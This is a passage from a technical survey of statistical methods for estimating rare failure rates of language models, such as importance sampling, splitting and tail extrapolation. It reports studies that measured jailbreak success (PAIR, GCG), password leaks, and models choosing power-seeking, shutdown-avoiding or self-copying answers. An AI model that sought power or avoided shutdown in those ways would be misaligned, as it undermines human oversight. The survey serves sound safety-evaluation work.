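| Event | True probability | Ordinary samples | Samples from proposal | Saving in compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One token appears | 1 in 10–100 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
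| Three words, in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words, any order | 1 in 269,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |

The first row averages ten events. Three words appearing in any order was the most common event in the table, but it needed the most samples from the proposal because the proposal had to cover every ordering. Unsafe behaviour can presumably take many more forms than that, so the single-token results are probably a best case. Training a proposal isn't worthwhile for common events. When three words appeared in order in 0.26% of texts, ordinary sampling was about 60 times more efficient.

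The method also worked on longer texts, within the range tested. At 50 tokens, it needed about 1,100 samples for single-token events of the same rarity and still reduced compute by a factor of about 950. On the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it needed about four times as many samples as on GPT-2 at the same length. Across both models, it reduced the number of samples in 230 of 235 single-token tests.

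Yang and colleagues also show that squared relative error, a common measure of accuracy, can favour proposals that miss failures. It can't exceed 1 when an estimate is too low, even if the estimate is zero, but it is 81 when an estimate is ten times too high. In one of their tests, the estimates for an event with a probability of about one in ten billion were the worst but appeared to improve the most, because nearly all of them were too low. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors on a logarithmic scale and report the 95th percentile over repeated runs.

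### Sampling from a tilted distribution

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid building a second model by borrowing a technique from statistical physics. They choose a numerical score φ(y) for each text and define a tilted distribution,

p_λ(y) = p(y) e^(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ).

A negative λ favours texts with high scores, and a positive one favours low scores. Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight p/p_λ equals Z(λ) e^(λφ(y)), so it depends only on the score and no longer contains a product of token ratios. However, the evaluator now needs to sample from p_λ and estimate Z(λ).

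They sample with a Markov chain, a random walk like Wu and Hilton's but through responses instead of inputs. Each step cuts the current text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. They run chains at several values of λ, so that some sample moderately unusual texts and others extreme ones. They then use the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a standard method from chemistry, to estimate all the Z(λ) together and combine the samples into one distribution.

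They tested this on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The model continued a story about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. One target was the text's log-probability under the model. The other was the automated readability index, which rises with word and sentence length and roughly gives the school level needed to read a text. Neither target measures harm, although text that a child can't read is a kind of failure for this model.

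With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, the chains reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. They also produced an odd failure, in which some of the least readable texts had a high probability under the model because they were repetitive. One added "ru" to the rhinoceros's name dozens of times. Dorman and colleagues suggest counting repeated tokens as an early warning, because the readability index needs several complete sentences.

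Samples from a Markov chain aren't independent, and a chain that hasn't run long enough may not have reached the texts it should be sampling. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each chain's samples, along with every setting of λ at which separate chains gave results that differed too much. They calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole chains. For the rarest scores, the intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from ordinary sampling.

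Dorman and colleagues then checked how much the estimates changed when they doubled the length of the chains. In the tails, some estimates changed by nearly as much as their value, so these are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. The change was sometimes as large as the half-width of the confidence interval. Resampling chains can't reveal an error that all of them share, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. They conclude that longer chains would help more than additional ones.

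Yang and colleagues tried this method on five of their single-token events, with slightly more compute than their own method used. The table gives the number of occurrences per 100 million texts.

| True value | Markov chains | Iterative unalignment |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 61,594 | 60,048 | 61,927 |
| 1,146 | 740 | 748 |
| 178 | 0 | 242 |
| 12 | 0 | 9.4 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 1.3 |

The chains never reached the three rarest events. The usual convergence check can still pass when this happens, because chains that all miss the same region agree with one another, just as the weights from a lopsided proposal do. The comparison comes from the developers of the competing method, who did not tune λ for each event, so a specialist might get further. But tuning requires a score that rises gradually as a text approaches the failure. Readability is already such a score. Behaviours graded only yes or no need a substitute,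 and Dorman and colleagues expect that finding a suitable one will be a major part of applying their method to them.

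## Reaching rare failures in stages

Importance sampling needs a second model that fails often. Splitting uses only the original model and concentrates on runs that have already gone part of the way towards a failure. Suppose every failing run must pass through stages F₁, F₂ and so on up to F_L, which is the failure itself. Then

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_L | F_(L−1)).

The evaluator starts a batch of runs, keeps those that reach the first stage, copies them until the batch is full again, and lets the copies continue. The copies diverge because the model samples later tokens at random. The share of runs that reach each stage estimates one factor of the product.

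If a failure has five stages with a probability of 0.1 each, its overall probability is 1 in 100,000. Splitting with 1,000 runs per stage takes 5,000 runs, most of which only continue earlier runs. Direct sampling would need about 10 million runs to see 100 cases. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of splitting, because 100 direct cases give a typical error of 10%, while the product of the five stage estimates has a typical error of about 21%. Direct sampling would need 2.2 million runs to reach the same 21% error, which is still 440 times as many as splitting needs.

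### Why copies are worth less than new runs

The 21% figure assumes that the runs at each stage are independent, but copies of one run share everything up to the point of copying. In the example, 100 survivors are each copied ten times to make 1,000 runs. If the outcomes of copies from the same survivor have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 1,000 copies give about as much information as 360 independent runs. The typical error rises to about 33%, which direct sampling could match with roughly 900,000 runs. The real error can be larger, because this calculation ignores the correlation between copies that share an ancestor from an earlier stage.

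The failures found this way also resemble one another. Even if every run were equally likely to progress, the roughly 100 failures at the end would come from only about 33 of the original 1,000 runs. Copying an agent's run partway through also requires copying its files and the state of its tools.

### The progress score

To decide which runs to copy, the evaluator needs a number that rises as a run approaches failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in subset simulation, which engineers have used for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail. An expert writes a formula for how close a structure is to failing. The algorithm scores a batch of random cases and sets a cut-off that keeps the top tenth. It then makes small random changes to copies of those cases, rejecting any change that takes a case below the cut-off, and repeats the process with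 a higher cut-off. Each factor is therefore about 0.1, and nobody has to choose the stages in advance.

The ideal score for a language model's partial output would be the probability that it will end in a failure, but nobody knows that probability. A substitute only needs to separate beginnings that are more likely to lead to failure from those that are less likely. It can't do this if failures come without warning. If an agent works normally for 199 steps and deletes a database on the 200th, selecting runs by their conduct so far would mean choosing them for reasons unrelated to the failure at every earlier stage.

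A different problem arises when a model can reach the same failure in several ways. In the earlier importance-sampling example, a model complied at once in 2 of every 100,000 responses and refused before complying in another 8. A score based on how harmful the text is so far would favour immediate compliance. If the algorithm discards every response that starts with a refusal, the estimate will be about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate, however many runs the evaluator uses.

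### Weighted Ensemble: splitting real text

Weighted Ensemble avoids this bias by keeping some responses of every kind and giving each a weight. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method from physical simulations. It works on real text and estimates the chance that a model's response to one fixed prompt will be a failure.

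All partial responses start with equal weight. At each checkpoint, the algorithm sorts them into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations, dividing the group's total weight equally among them. If 990 of 1,000 responses look ordinary and ten look suspicious, each group gets 500 continuations. Each continuation of an ordinary response then has a weight of 0.00198, and each continuation of a suspicious one has a weight of 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the completed responses that fail.

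Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average for any grouping, but a bad grouping can make it very noisy. In the late-compliance example, suppose 500 continuations represent the refusals, which make up nearly all of the probability. The chance that any of them will comply later is only about 4%, but a single case would add 0.002 to the estimate, 20 times the true rate.

They also derive the variance for large samples. After each checkpoint, a group contributes

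(π²/α) × (U + V),

where π is the group's share of the original model's responses and α its share of the continuations. U measures how much the chance of failure changes before the next checkpoint, and V how much it varies within the group. Giving more continuations to a rare group lowers α for the common ones, which raises their contribution. The method beats direct sampling only if the total, including the variance from the opening segment, is below p(1 − p), where p is the probability of failure.

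A toxicity or harmfulness score is a natural way to form groups, but the first few words of a text contain little information for scoring. Liu and colleagues therefore use k-means to group early text by similarity of the model's activations, and switch to the score at a later checkpoint.

In one test, the children's-story model TinyStories-33M continued a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet. The target was a continuation that a toxicity classifier scored above a threshold. About a million direct samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. The baselines were Angell and colleagues' importance sampling and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer partial texts towards the target.

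| Method | Mean estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation | Efficiency (direct sampling = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.63 |

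Liu and colleagues report the first three efficiencies, and the same calculation from the standard deviations gives the other two. The best grouping only doubled the efficiency of direct sampling, and a single estimate was still typically wrong by more than its own size. But about 97% of runs with this grouping produced at least one failure, compared with an expected 16% for direct sampling with the same budget.

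The paper reports an error of 4.2% for this version and 1.0% for another activation-based version. These figures don't show which method is more accurate, because the reference estimate is based on about 13 cases and the true probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. Estimating that probability to within 1% would take about 800 million samples.

The second test used harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Each estimate used 1,024 samples, and the reference values came from 10,000 direct samples. The results for three requests to Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

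| Request category | Reference probability | Error, Weighted Ensemble | Error, Angell and colleagues' method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 13.9% | 30.9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 15.8% | 43.8% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 25.6% | 128.8% |

None of these failures is very rare. If the reported spreads are again standard deviations, direct sampling would have been at least as precise for the two common failures, and Weighted Ensemble had a clear advantage only for illegal goods. The evidence for that advantage is weak because there were only five repeats per request.

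A more distinctive advantage is that an evaluator can reuse the samples if the definition of failure changes. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Estimates from the activation-based versions were within about 2% of the new reference. Estimates from both baselines were about 60% off, because their samples were concentrated on text that met the old definition.

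### SCARCE: closeness to known failures

SCARCE replaces the engineer's formula with a score learned from labelled examples. An encoder turns each item into an embedding, and a "ruler" measures how close the embedding is to known failures. Subset simulation then proceeds as usual.

Wang and colleagues first tested this on an image classifier for handwritten digits. Based on a million direct samples per image, a small disturbance changed the classifier's answer with an average probability of 0.4%. SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a conventional subset simulation, which overestimated the probability by a factor of 2.4. But SCARCE used about 660,000 to 715,000 queries per image, not many fewer than the million used for direct sampling, and the event isn't especially rare.

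In the language-model test, Qwen 2.5 14B used an attack called PAIR against Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting its prompts over 20 turns. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the responses, and its activations supplied the embeddings. The data covered 2,016 harmful and benign behaviours.

Wang and colleagues estimate the probability of failure for an assumed population of users, in which a share η attack the model in this way and everyone else causes no failures. The probability is then η times the attack's success rate, which was between 5% and 25%. If η is 1 in 1,000, that is 5 to 25 failures per 100,000. Failures are rare here only because η is assumed to be small, so an evaluator could skip splitting and multiply the measured success rate by η, as Wang and colleagues do to calculate their reference values.

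The score doesn't define a jailbreak exactly, so SCARCE estimates how often the score exceeds a threshold, then multiplies that rate by precision and divides it by recall, both measured on labelled data. The next table gives each ruler's error, averaged over five attack turns and values of η from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

| Ruler | Average error |
|---|---:|
| First principal component | 2.6% |
| Direction from the normal average to the failure average | 2.8% |
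| Fisher discriminant | 17.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance to failures | 56.6% |
| Logistic regression | 115% |
| Direction between averages, rotated by 90° | 3,996% |

The rotated direction was the most accurate ruler for digits and by far the worst for jailbreaks, so a ruler's accuracy on one task is weak evidence that it will be accurate on another. The 2.6% error also implies more precision than the test had, because the reference values are uncertain by about ±28% on average.

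Logistic regression separated the two classes well on average but let too many harmless items over the threshold. With P_b and P_h for the shares of benign and harmful items above it, the relative error from this leakage is

((1 − η)/η) × (P_b/P_h).

When η is 1 in 1,000, the estimate doubles if benign items cross the threshold just a thousandth as often as harmful ones. Wang and colleagues propose choosing a ruler by a measure sensitive to this leakage. The measure ranked the best ruler first, but they tested it on only six families of rulers.

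They then tried another attack style, modelled on GCG, which searches for strings of text that defeat a model's safeguards. The best ruler was still useful, but the estimate was 42% too low when they used the old precision and recall. Measuring precision and recall again on the new attacks reduced the error to 2.9%, so a new kind of attack requires new labelled examples.

With 95% confidence, SCARCE's estimate is also at most 20 times the true probability. For an estimate of 1 in 10,000, the true probability is therefore at least 1 in 200,000, at the same confidence. This guarantee holds whenever the evaluator stops, provided each stage's estimate is not too high on average. Safety evaluators usually need an upper limit on the risk, which the guarantee does not provide.

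### GA-AMLS: splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS) to Wu and Hilton's task of estimating how often a random input makes a chosen token a small transformer's top prediction. It uses the same models, kinds of input and reference values as Wu and Hilton, with target probabilities down to one in a billion. GA-AMLS does not produce text or prompts.

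For this task there is an exact progress score. It is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the target wins when the score passes zero. The algorithm works in four steps:

1. Collect the final-layer activations for 65,536 random inputs and rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Fit a Student-t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does, to each coordinate.
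3. Score 2,000 sets of activations, keep the top 40%, and copy them to restore the original number.
4. Make 900 small random moves from each copy, guided by the fitted distribution and never falling below the cut-off, then repeat from step 3 with a higher cut-off.

Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The moves also make the copies less alike. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, the correlation between successive scores faded within tens of moves.

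The result is a probability under the fitted distribution, which equals the probability over real inputs only if the distribution is accurate far into its tails. Some of the activations may also not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 target tokens for hexadecimal input to the two-layer model. With a bell curve, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That share fell to 8% with the standard Student-t distribution and to zero with one that had still heavier tails. An evaluator facing a new behaviour would have no reference values to help them choose a distribution.

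Repeating the procedure doesn't reveal such errors. In a follow-up with 264 targets, some chosen because their first estimates were far too low, five runs on the same target usually agreed to within about 25%. But across targets, the standard deviation of the errors ranged from a factor of about 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the kind of input.

### How to score the estimates

Whether GA-AMLS beats its baselines depends on the penalty for underestimates. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Yang and colleagues prefer to measure errors on a logarithmic scale. Both measures are infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoid this problem with a fitted adjustment, but Parulekar and Liu object that the adjustment requires known probabilities.

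They propose a loss that stays finite and makes the penalty explicit. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, a tenfold error receives about the same penalty in either direction, and larger values penalise underestimates more. At α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an estimator minimises its expected loss by reporting its actual estimate. Multiplying the loss by q^(α−2) before averaging makes a tenfold error count about equally for common and rare targets.

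The table gives average losses, where lower is better. Quadratic Logit Decomposition is Wu and Hilton's activation-based method, and the importance-sampling rows use whichever of their two methods did better.

| Penalty | Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Roughly equal (α = 1.5) | GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| | Importance sampling | 225 | 443 | 380 |
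| Heavier for underestimates (α = 2) | GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| | Importance sampling | 83,800 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

GA-AMLS does best when overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, apart from a near tie on the two-layer model. Quadratic Logit Decomposition does best when underestimates are penalised more, because its errors are mostly overestimates. Importance sampling comes last, although it came first in Wu and Hilton's comparison. Without the fitted adjustment, its many estimates of zero are penalised in full. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had made Quadratic Logit Decomposition look worse.

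The choice of ε strongly affects the losses of methods that return zero. With the value used for the equal-penalty rows, a tenfold error gives a loss of about 3, while an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 for a one-in-a-billion event and 3,400 for a one-in-100,000 event. Parulekar and Liu found that larger values of ε greatly reduced the losses for importance sampling, but the comparison between the two activation-based methods was stable. They did not give the methods equal compute, however. GA-AMLS took three to seven times as long per target as importance sampling, and 300 to 400 times as long as Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

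Noise in the reference values also affects the ranking. For a one-in-a-billion target, the reference value has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest reference cases, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition under equal penalties. It still did in all three models for targets with 50 to 200 reference cases (probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million).

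## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Importance sampling and splitting usually have to produce a rare failure before they can measure it. Extrapolation instead measures more common failures and extends the trend to rarer ones. Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation does this with a model's activations. Other methods extrapolate measured failure probabilities, either across many prompts or across a series of related models.

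### The largest of many draws

Extreme value theory describes the largest of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three families as the number of draws grows. Distributions with very heavy tails, such as the Pareto, lead to the Fréchet family. Many distributions with a hard upper limit lead to the reverse Weibull family, and those whose tails fall off roughly exponentially lead to the Gumbel family.

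In the simplest Gumbel case, the share of draws above a high value x is about e^(−(x − μ)/β), where μ sets the location of the tail and β its width. The logarithm of this share falls linearly as x increases, so an evaluator can fit a line to the highest values observed and extend it to higher values not yet seen.

Not every distribution in the Gumbel family has such a straight tail. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the bell curve as an example. Its tail falls faster and faster, so a straight line fitted to the visible part gives forecasts that are too high.

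### Forecasting the riskiest query

In February 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this line to forecast how risky the worst query in a large deployment would be. They start with the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.00005 has a score of about −2.3, and a probability of 0.17 has a score of about −0.6. They chose this score partly by analogy with the power laws that describe how a model's loss falls during training, so whether its tail is straight is a question for experiments.

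The researchers take the ten highest scores among m test queries. They assign the highest a share of 1/m, the next 2/m, and so on, then fit

log(share) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n and converting the score back to a probability gives a power law,

−log Q(n) = C n^(1/a),

where C is a constant. With 1,000 test queries, the ten points cover shares from 1% to 0.1%, a factor of ten. A forecast for a million queries extends the line by a further factor of 1,000.

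Suppose −log Q is 10 at n = 1,000 queries and falls as n^(−0.25). At a million queries it is 10 × 1,000^(−0.25), or about 1.78. The riskiest query's probability, Q, has then risen from about 0.00005 to 0.17, although no test query had a probability close to 0.17. The table shows the results for slightly different exponents.

| Exponent | Q at 1,000 queries | Q at 10,000 | Q at 100,000 | Q at 1 million |
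|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.20 | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| −0.25 | 0.00005 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| −0.30 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The exponent has an even larger effect on the estimated frequency of very risky queries. With an exponent of −0.25, one query in 43 million has an elicitation probability above 50%. With −0.30 it is one in 7 million, and with −0.20 it is one in 625 million.

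Errors of this size are likely because, even if the tail is perfectly straight, ten scores determine its slope only to within about a third. An exponent a third too small or too large would change the forecast for a million queries from 0.17 to 0.04 or 0.37.

The forecasts also tend to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this happens even with a perfectly straight tail, partly because the method fits rank against score and then inverts the line, which turns random scatter into extra slope. By their calculation, a thousandfold extrapolation from ten points would overestimate the score in the example by about 0.7 on average, which corresponds to a forecast of 0.42 instead of 0.17. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it could make a developer delay a model unnecessarily.

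### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic's researchers tested the method on misuse and on misaligned actions. For misuse, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured how likely four models were to give one specific harmful answer to each query. For misaligned actions, they generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the misaligned answers to 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

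The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from up to 90,000 others, so the largest extrapolation was 900-fold. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts the average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Forecast | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
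| Misuse: share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure, one response per query | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: share of queries above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

The straight line clearly does better. Its average error is large, a factor of 47, but a minority of very large misses accounts for much of it, and the probabilities in this test range over tens of orders of magnitude. In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Anthropic reports 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

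The small errors for misaligned actions are less impressive because many questions already had a high probability in the test set. For questions where no test query exceeded 50%, the average absolute error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

The probability of one exact answer is easy to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and counted those containing a key term. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among as many as 10,000. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the highest probability would stay the same. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

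This is the most realistic of the misuse tests, but it covers only probabilities large enough to measure with a few hundred rollouts. An evaluator needs about 200,000 rollouts to see ten failures on a query with an elicitation probability of 0.00005, so measuring 1,000 such queries would take 200 million rollouts. The researchers suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, or using importance sampling.

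They also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries, a cheaper one that could write more and a better one that could write fewer. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always using the model that was usually the right choice. When the choice made more than a 100-fold difference, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

### Extrapolating between two models

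The power law describes how risk varies across queries, but an evaluator can estimate the failure rate on a single prompt by extrapolating across models. Developers often have a less safe version of a model, such as one from before safety training, that fails frequently on the same prompt. The evaluator can blend the two models' next-token predictions in different proportions to create a series of intermediate models. They can then measure the failure rate where it is high and extend the trend to the safe model.

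In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (May 2026), Pernice and Aranguri blended a less safe model (α = 0) with the original model (α = 1). They found that the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in α, as long as the rate is below about 50%. If the blend complies with a harmful request 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, extending the line gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

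Small samples make this line unstable. A rate of 1% produces one case in 100 rollouts on average. If two cases occurred by chance, the line through the same two points would give an extrapolated rate of 16 in 100,000. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this problem by fitting the line to more points, spaced 0.05 apart, with 13 to 100 rollouts at each.

They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using standard harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They measured how well the forecasts separated requests that the model obeyed at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it never obeyed. The method matched the AUROC of direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

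The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking prompts, not to estimating how often the model complies. The AUROC would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. Pernice and Aranguri plot individual forecasts against the observed rates but don't report an average error. Rare grading errors, which add up over 100,000 rollouts, may also have put some requests in the wrong group.

The method also beat importance sampling, but the version tested sampled directly from the less safe model. Angell and colleagues' version moves the altered model closer to the target, so it would probably have performed better.

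### Estimating the slope from one batch

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) starts with two versions of a model, from before and after the fine-tuning that made a failure rare. It treats the difference between the versions as one step and moves several steps in the less safe direction, until failures are common. The method needs labels at only one point on this path.

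To choose where to measure, ALE generates unlabelled responses along the path and computes how far their distribution has moved from the earlier version's. This distance tends to level off when nearly every response fails. ALE uses the distance to estimate the shape of the failure curve, then picks a point before the curve bends.

People or an automated test label about 1,000 responses at that point, which gives the failure rate. The same responses also give the slope. The failure rate P(t) at t steps from the fine-tuned model is the sum of the probabilities p_t(y) of all failing responses y, so

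d log P(t)/dt = average over failures of d log p_t(y)/dt.

The two models' token probabilities show how quickly each sampled failure becomes more or less likely along the path. The average of those rates is the slope s of the log failure rate, and the estimate for the fine-tuned model is

P(0) ≈ P(t) e^(−st).

In one task, the model should write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing information through its running time, and it fails if it uses an ordinary equality test. At 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model, 124 of 1,024 responses (12%) failed. The estimated failure rate for the fine-tuned model would be about 3 in 100,000 with a slope of 1.5, and about 2 in 100,000 with a slope of 1.6.

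Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates for versions of Qwen3-8B, some as low as a few in 100,000. Of these, 29 involved single code expressions and 12 involved whole functions from CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether code works and is secure. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate in 37 cases. For the single expressions, it used an average of about 3,600 rollouts per task, including the 1,024 labelled ones, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of rollouts. With the same number of labels, ALE's median error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.1 for a line fitted to four points.

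These are strong results for short pieces of code. But the 41 cases exclude failures seen fewer than five times in the direct sample, so they provide little evidence about much rarer ones. ALE also gives no estimate if more than half of the labelled responses fail. The researchers added this rule after seeing the reference results for one task, where the estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high.

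Importance sampling was more accurate on the single expressions when it used about four times as many labels to choose its proposal. The functions were harder because the model could fail in several ways. The next table gives selected estimates divided by the directly measured rate, so a perfect estimate would be 1. The last column gives the share of directly sampled failures whose code also appeared among the failures generated along the path.

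| Task and model version | Direct rate, per 100,000 | ALE | Importance sampling, same batch | Failures also seen along path |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encryption, later | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| File conversion, step 8 | 10 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| File conversion, step 9 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Encryption, earlier | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Key size, later | 9 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |
| Search patterns, later | 19 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

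ALE did better than importance sampling where the path missed most of the real failures, but some of its accuracy there may be luck. In the file-conversion task, the path was meant to make unsafe file loading more common. In all 13 failures in the two direct samples, the code used the safe loader but failed the security test because it didn't catch an error. ALE's estimate was 0.86 times the true rate, so it nearly matched the frequency of a different kind of failure from the one the path was meant to make more common. One training step later, the same approach gave an estimate about one-eighth of the true rate.

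### Training a model to have predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that the line fits better. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a collection of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They fit the line to the test set's ten highest scores and penalise the squared difference between the scores the line forecasts and the highest scores in the deployment set.

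On its own, this penalty often made models predictable by making many of their failures more likely. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk. A further penalty keeps the model's other behaviour close to the original.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attacks, and about 0.3% were much stronger. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no strong attacks, while a deployment set of 891 contained about three on average. Training reduced the typical error in forecasts of the highest leak probability from a factor of about 57 to a factor of 1.8, and made leaks far less likely. Ordinary training against leaks reduced them by about as much, but improved the forecasts less and changed the model's other behaviour much more.

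The gain was much smaller on the 8-billion-parameter version, where the typical error fell only from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9 in three runs. The held-out passwords were new to the model, but the types of attack were the same ones used in training. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a known type of rare failure more predictable, but it doesn't test whether the forecasts would hold for a type of attack that the developer had left out of training.

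The tails of real data can have quite different shapes. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 WildChat conversations to forecast the highest scores among 50,000. On average, the forecast for toxicity was much too high, probably because the straight line doesn't account for the upper limit on toxicity scores. The error for the average improbability of the text was close to what their theory predicts for a smooth tail. A method that works for one score may therefore fail for another on the same conversations.

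### When rare failures have a different cause

All these methods assume that the same mechanism causes the measured failures and the rare ones. A good fit to the measured failures is only weak evidence for this, because a second mechanism could cause rare failures but almost none of the measured ones.

One way to break the assumption is to mix different types of prompt. Suppose the earlier power law describes ordinary queries, but one query in 100,000 is of a special type that makes the model fail 90% of the time. If ε is the share of special queries, m the number of test queries and N the number in deployment, Schwarzer and Niekum give the probability that the special type is missing from the test but present in deployment as about

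e^(−mε) (1 − e^(−Nε)).

For 1,000 test queries and a million in deployment, this is 99%. The forecast for the riskiest query would be about 0.17, but the deployment would contain about ten queries with a probability of 0.9. Fitting a different curve to the test scores can't correct the forecast, because those scores contain no information about the special type. Adjusting the forecast by its past errors wouldn't help either, unless the test scores predicted when the special type would appear.

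A separate cause of failure can also make an extrapolation between models wrong. In the earlier blending example, the failure rate fell from 10% to 1%, and the line predicted 1 in 100,000 for the original model. Suppose the model also has an unrelated fault, shared by both versions, that causes a failure in one response in 10,000. The measured 1% would become 1.01%, a change too small to notice, but the original model's true rate would be 11 in 100,000.

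If a prompt lacks the trigger a failure needs, even a perfect extrapolation estimates only the failure rate without the trigger. Making the model less safe may produce many failures on the same prompt, but those failures would have a different cause.

A mild change in the user population might make every type of risky query in the power-law example ten times as common. A million queries would then carry the risk that ten million did before, and the forecast for the riskiest query would rise from 0.17 to 0.37. An evaluator who knew the new proportions could correct for this. The change would be more severe if attackers invented a new method after release, because the old queries would give no basis for a correction. Anthropic assumed in its experiments that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, so it did not measure the effect of either change.

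### Checks on held-out data

An evaluator can test a forecasting method by making a forecast from a small part of the data and comparing it with the rest. With 100,000 queries, they could forecast from 100 to 1,000, from 1,000 to 10,000, and from 1,000 to the remaining 99,000. If the errors grow quickly as the forecasts extend to larger numbers of queries, there is little reason to trust a forecast for a million. Repeating the test with different random splits shows how much the result depends on which ten queries happened to score highest.

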